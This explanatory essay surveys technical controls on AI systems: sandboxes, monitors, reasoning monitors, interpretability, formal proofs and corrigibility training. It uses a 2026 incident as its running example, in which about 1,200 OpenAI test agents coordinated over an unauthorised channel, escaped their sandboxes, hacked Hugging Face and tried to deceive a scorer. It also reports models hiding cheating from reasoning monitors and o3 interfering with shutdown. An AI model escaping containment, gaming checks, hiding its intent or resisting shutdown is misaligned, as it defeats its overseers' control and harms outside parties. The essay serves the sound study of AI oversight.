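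## Technical controls that do not wait for a person's judgement

When the programmer's agent asks to delete "old-backup", preventing the loss depends on her noticing the danger and the agent respecting her refusal. A script that blocks the deletion of any file without a second copy doesn't depend on either. It applies the same rule to the fortieth request as to the first, at any hour, in a fraction of a second. In the earlier formula, a control that checks every action of a certain kind before it runs has an *r* of 1 for that kind of action. If the control also blocks harmful actions by itself, *h* is 1 too, and only its detection rate matters.

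Such controls also take little effort to repeat. The example firm needed 56 reviewers to read its agents' 10,000 actions a day, while a script could check them all on one computer. But technical controls vary greatly in what they guarantee, and some provide no guarantee at all.

### Limits on what a system can reach

The simplest control is to keep a system away from anything it could damage. A firm can deny a system permission to alter a disk, or run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few or no connections to other computers. While the limit holds, the protection doesn't depend on the agent's aims or cleverness.

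The limit fails if the software enforcing it has a flaw, or if someone has left another route open. Either problem is more likely to matter when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents working independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one gets out (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery may let all of them out.

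OpenAI's agents exchanged messages before and during their attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it.

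The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in the channel. The agents looked for solutions elsewhere because they couldn't find them by legitimate means.

People therefore still have to decide what access an isolated agent needs for its work, and predict what it might do if it can't finish the job. OpenAI has since added separate network limits at two levels, so that a failure in one should not expose everything else. The company now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

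### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Automated systems raised most of the alarms. The table, drawn from the accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, lists the main warnings in 2026 and what people did about them.

| Date | Warning | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
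| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An OpenAI monitor raised an alert after a shared service failed | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the intrusion | Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
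| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day |

A system that uses language models to pick out real threats from a mass of security data first detected the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face hasn't given a time for the first alert, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long detection took, but the agents had more than two days inside. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

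Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that the company did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until about 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The accounts agree on this but differ on when the two companies first communicated about the hack. Reuters' sources, in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said it was on or around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

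The decision on 27 June is the clearest human failure, though an understandable one. The alert concerned activity that looked like hacking, and staff traced it to a hacking test, so they could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack two weeks later, because other agents could have found the same opportunities. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

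Outside investigators can't settle the question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent at OpenAI. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the June decision and the discovery on 20 July, so the public account of how OpenAI's staff responded comes mainly from OpenAI.

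### Automated monitors

A monitor examines what a system does and raises an alarm, or blocks the action, when something looks wrong. Unlike a sandbox, it isn't guaranteed to work in any particular case. It has a detection rate, as a human reviewer does, but the rate doesn't drop with fatigue.

An alarm can stop a test automatically, or it can alert a person who then decides whether to stop it. On 27 June the monitor's alarm left the decision to a person, and the test continued. OpenAI has since changed the default from continuing to pausing. Its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

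Stopping by default costs money, but often less than waiting. Suppose a pause costs a firm £5,000 in delayed work and, if the alarm is real, prevents a breach that would cost £2 million. The firm should pause whenever the alarm has more than a one in 400 chance of being real. A responder who pauses only when an alarm is probably real will ignore far too many alarms.

That arithmetic can favour stopping too readily, because blocking can also do harm. When Hugging Face began investigating the attack, it first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

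A more sophisticated filter might not have helped, since either side can issue the same commands. The two sides differed in who was asking and why, and someone would have had to establish that beforehand and enter it as an exception. People also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate and which alarms should stop the work without first asking a person.

OpenAI already offers customers a monitor in which a second model reviews risky actions before they are carried out. The company says this monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it re-examined. But OpenAI tested this after it knew what had gone wrong, on agents that hadn't faced the monitor during the attack. If they had, they might have tried something else. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the people who set up the monitor hadn't seen.

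### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read it. This sometimes reveals an intention before any harm occurs, and it can distinguish an honest mistake from cheating when the actions look alike. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that saw a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of one kind of cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

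The agents in the Hugging Face incident also wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated scorer. It claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given the agents' openness, but the page would have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June.

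The text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Baker and colleagues also tried penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time.

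Those questions didn't require much reasoning, so the model may have used the hint without writing about it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks, which models couldn't do without writing out the steps, and found that the models then had great difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore work better against complicated schemes than against harmful acts that take little thought. As models improve, the range of harmful acts they can carry out without writing anything down grows.

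The protection seems to be weakening. OpenAI has said that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less dependable. Even a moderate decline matters a great deal to a firm that relies on the monitor. If the share of bad actions it catches falls from 95 to 70 per cent, it misses six times as many, but its reports look as tidy as before.

Developers have to measure this again for each model, and someone has to decide when the monitor is too weak to rely on. Developers also have to resist penalising every suspicious thought, which would make the model's reasoning look cleaner but could make it useless as evidence.

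### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal workings could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. A language model computes its output through billions of numerical operations. Researchers look for patterns in the intermediate numbers that match particular ideas or steps of reasoning.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another part worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly answered that it had added the units and carried the one, which is the method taught in schools.

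Inspection can also reveal planted misbehaviour. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tested models deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activations predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that planted misbehaviour may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

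In a more realistic trial that combined several methods, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all succeeded within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams got much of their evidence from the training data, so the result supports giving investigators wide access more than it supports any single technique.

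None of this is a guarantee yet. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. A detector may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the test cases, such as a certain style of question. A person has to interpret the pattern and think of examples that would prove the interpretation wrong. Once researchers have settled on a detector, though, it can run on every action without their involvement.

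### Formal proof

A proof offers the strongest guarantee, but only for the narrowest kind of claim. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use for oranges. The proof relied on large computer calculations. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could verify.

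Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking formal proofs. An author states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Who wrote the proof and how persuasive it looks do not affect the check. An AI system can therefore search for a proof by any method, including ones nobody understands, and the kernel will reject the proof if a step is invalid.

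In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, many with proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel checks those proofs, so a referee doesn't have to read them line by line, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

The twin prime conjecture shows how a small slip can defeat the whole exercise. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. One way to state this is

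∀*N* ∃*p* (*p* > *N*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime)

In words, for any number *N*, there is a larger *p* that starts such a pair. If the author leaves out "*p* > *N*", the statement requires only that one such pair exists, and *p* = 3 proves it because 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a careless reader would mistake it for the solution to a famous problem.

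Similar mistakes can come from definitions. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a theorem that uses subtraction may mean something its author did not intend. Checking a statement therefore requires checking every definition it depends on.

Something close to this happened in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by Paul Erdős that had been listed as open. The proof was valid and surprisingly short. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the problem had two versions, which they could see only because they knew its history. Aristotle had proved the easier version, in which 1 counts as a power of every number. The harder version remained open.

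Still, Lean proofs greatly reduce the human work. Suppose a mathematician needs one day to check the statement and definitions in each manuscript, and ten days to read a full proof. If all 722 manuscripts had Lean proofs, one person could check the statements in a little over three years, compared with more than thirty years to read everything. Someone still has to read the manuscripts without Lean proofs in full, and OpenAI has warned that these could contain errors. Where there is a Lean proof, someone also has to compare the English text with the formal theorem, since the introduction may claim more than the kernel has checked.

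Programmers use the same method on software. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and it assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs take, but it can't supply the specification that a task like "run the payroll department well" lacks.

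The firm with the invoices could have someone prove that its clean-up script deletes a file only if an identical copy exists. The firm would still lose the invoices, despite a correct proof, if the only other copy were on a disk it planned to throw away on Friday.

### Training a system to accept correction

All the controls so far assume that a system might resist. Developers also try to make systems corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown without trying to undermine it. The off-switch theorem covers only systems that already share people's goals, so developers try to train corrigibility directly by rewarding a model when it complies.

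Training produces a tendency, which developers can measure only in the situations they think to test. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model was working through a list of problems when it received a message that the computer would soon shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, it interfered with the shutdown despite instructions to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

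Their result makes a drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation but is only partly reassuring. Instructions in real work are often ambiguous, and a system that resists shutdown because it is confused still keeps running when somebody wants it to stop.

Training can also reinforce unsafe behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, it found tasks in which the model had been rewarded for succeeding by going beyond its permitted tools. This behaviour became more common during training. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That result is preliminary, and the protection depends on staff leaving those safeguards on. They had switched them off for the July tests.

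A shutdown mechanism is more dependable if it works without the system's cooperation, for instance by cutting the power or revoking every password. People still have to know what is running. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On 29 July they shut down one more version they had since identified. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt all tests of a given type across the company at once.

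Some systems can't safely stop partway through a task. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave half of them in the old software and half in the new. Designers have to decide in advance how the system can stop safely and who may order it to stop.

A timer can stop the system without anyone ordering it to, for example after eight hours unless someone renews its permission. This protects against a reviewer who falls ill or never sees the alert. It does little about approval fatigue, because a reviewer may renew the permission every morning out of habit.

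### Whether people can stop reasoning about AI

Technical controls often make human reasoning unnecessary in individual cases, though not altogether. If the invoices are backed up on a locked disk, nobody has to decide whether a particular agent may alter that disk tonight. A kernel can check a long formal proof, and a person who tried to check each step would only add mistakes.

Some cases still need a person's judgement. An alarm may be ambiguous, as when a hacking test sets off a hacking detector. Or the right answer may depend on what somebody wants, as when the firm's owner has to decide whether to buy a larger disk to keep old invoices. A well-designed control can send her those few cases and handle the rest automatically.

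The claim fails more clearly for the judgements people make before and after a control acts. Before the July tests, OpenAI's staff had to decide which safeguards to switch off, which services agents could reach, and whether the tasks were possible. A control can enforce such decisions, but it can't identify bad ones. Testing needs judgement too, because someone has to imagine what an agent might attempt.

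Fixing a failure depends heavily on people working out what went wrong, as OpenAI's first attempt shows. On 5 and 6 July its staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and restricted what agents could do. They resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents got onto the internet again through a different weakness. The staff had treated the episode as a security fault and had not yet understood that many agents were cooperating to get around the limits, which made it likely that the agents would find another gap.

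According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that a proper investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. AI can help with the reading, as it did at Hugging Face, but the investigators have to decide which explanation the evidence supports and whether the tests should resume.

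### Human judgement at one remove

Defenders of human oversight sometimes argue that every safeguard depends on someone's decision. On this view, technical controls are only an indirect form of human judgement and can be no better than the people behind them.

People's judgement varies with the conditions they work in. Three engineers who spend a quiet week writing a rule about deletions can argue over it, try it on a thousand past cases and correct it before anyone relies on it. A programmer answering her fortieth approval prompt has ten seconds and no colleagues to consult. The rule and the approval both depend on human judgement, but the engineers' judgement will usually be better.

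Suppose the engineers' rule stops 4 of the example firm's 5 harmful actions a day. The 56 reviewers, each catching 60 per cent of the harmful actions they read, stopped 3. The rule can stop more even if the engineers are no better than the reviewers at spotting a harmful action, because the engineers did their thinking once, under good conditions, and the computer applies the result exactly every time. The rule may also block good work, so the firm would have to weigh that loss before dismissing the reviewers.

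Some controls also do things their makers can't. Hales's team verified the Kepler proof with two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, whose makers could not have checked it by hand. The makers had to get a small set of logical rules right, and other people have examined those rules for years. The computer could then apply them far more often than any person could.

Because a technical control applies its rule the same way every time, it also repeats its mistakes. A gap in the rule lets through every case that falls into it, whereas a second reviewer may catch what a tired one misses. An agent that finds the gap can use it repeatedly, and in July the agents could tell one another what they had found. OpenAI therefore now wants several independent controls at each stage.

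A technical control can also stop working over time. OpenAI warns that it isn't enough to establish security guarantees once, because small and apparently unrelated changes to a system can open a gap over days or weeks. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month that some change defeats a control without anyone noticing. After two years, the chance that the control still works is about 48 per cent (0.97²⁴). If the firm tests the control every three months and repairs any gap it finds, that chance never falls below about 91 per cent.

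OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to find such gaps. The models would test more often than any team of engineers could, and the engineers could spend their time on what the models find. The engineers would also have to plant some gaps themselves to learn how many the models miss.
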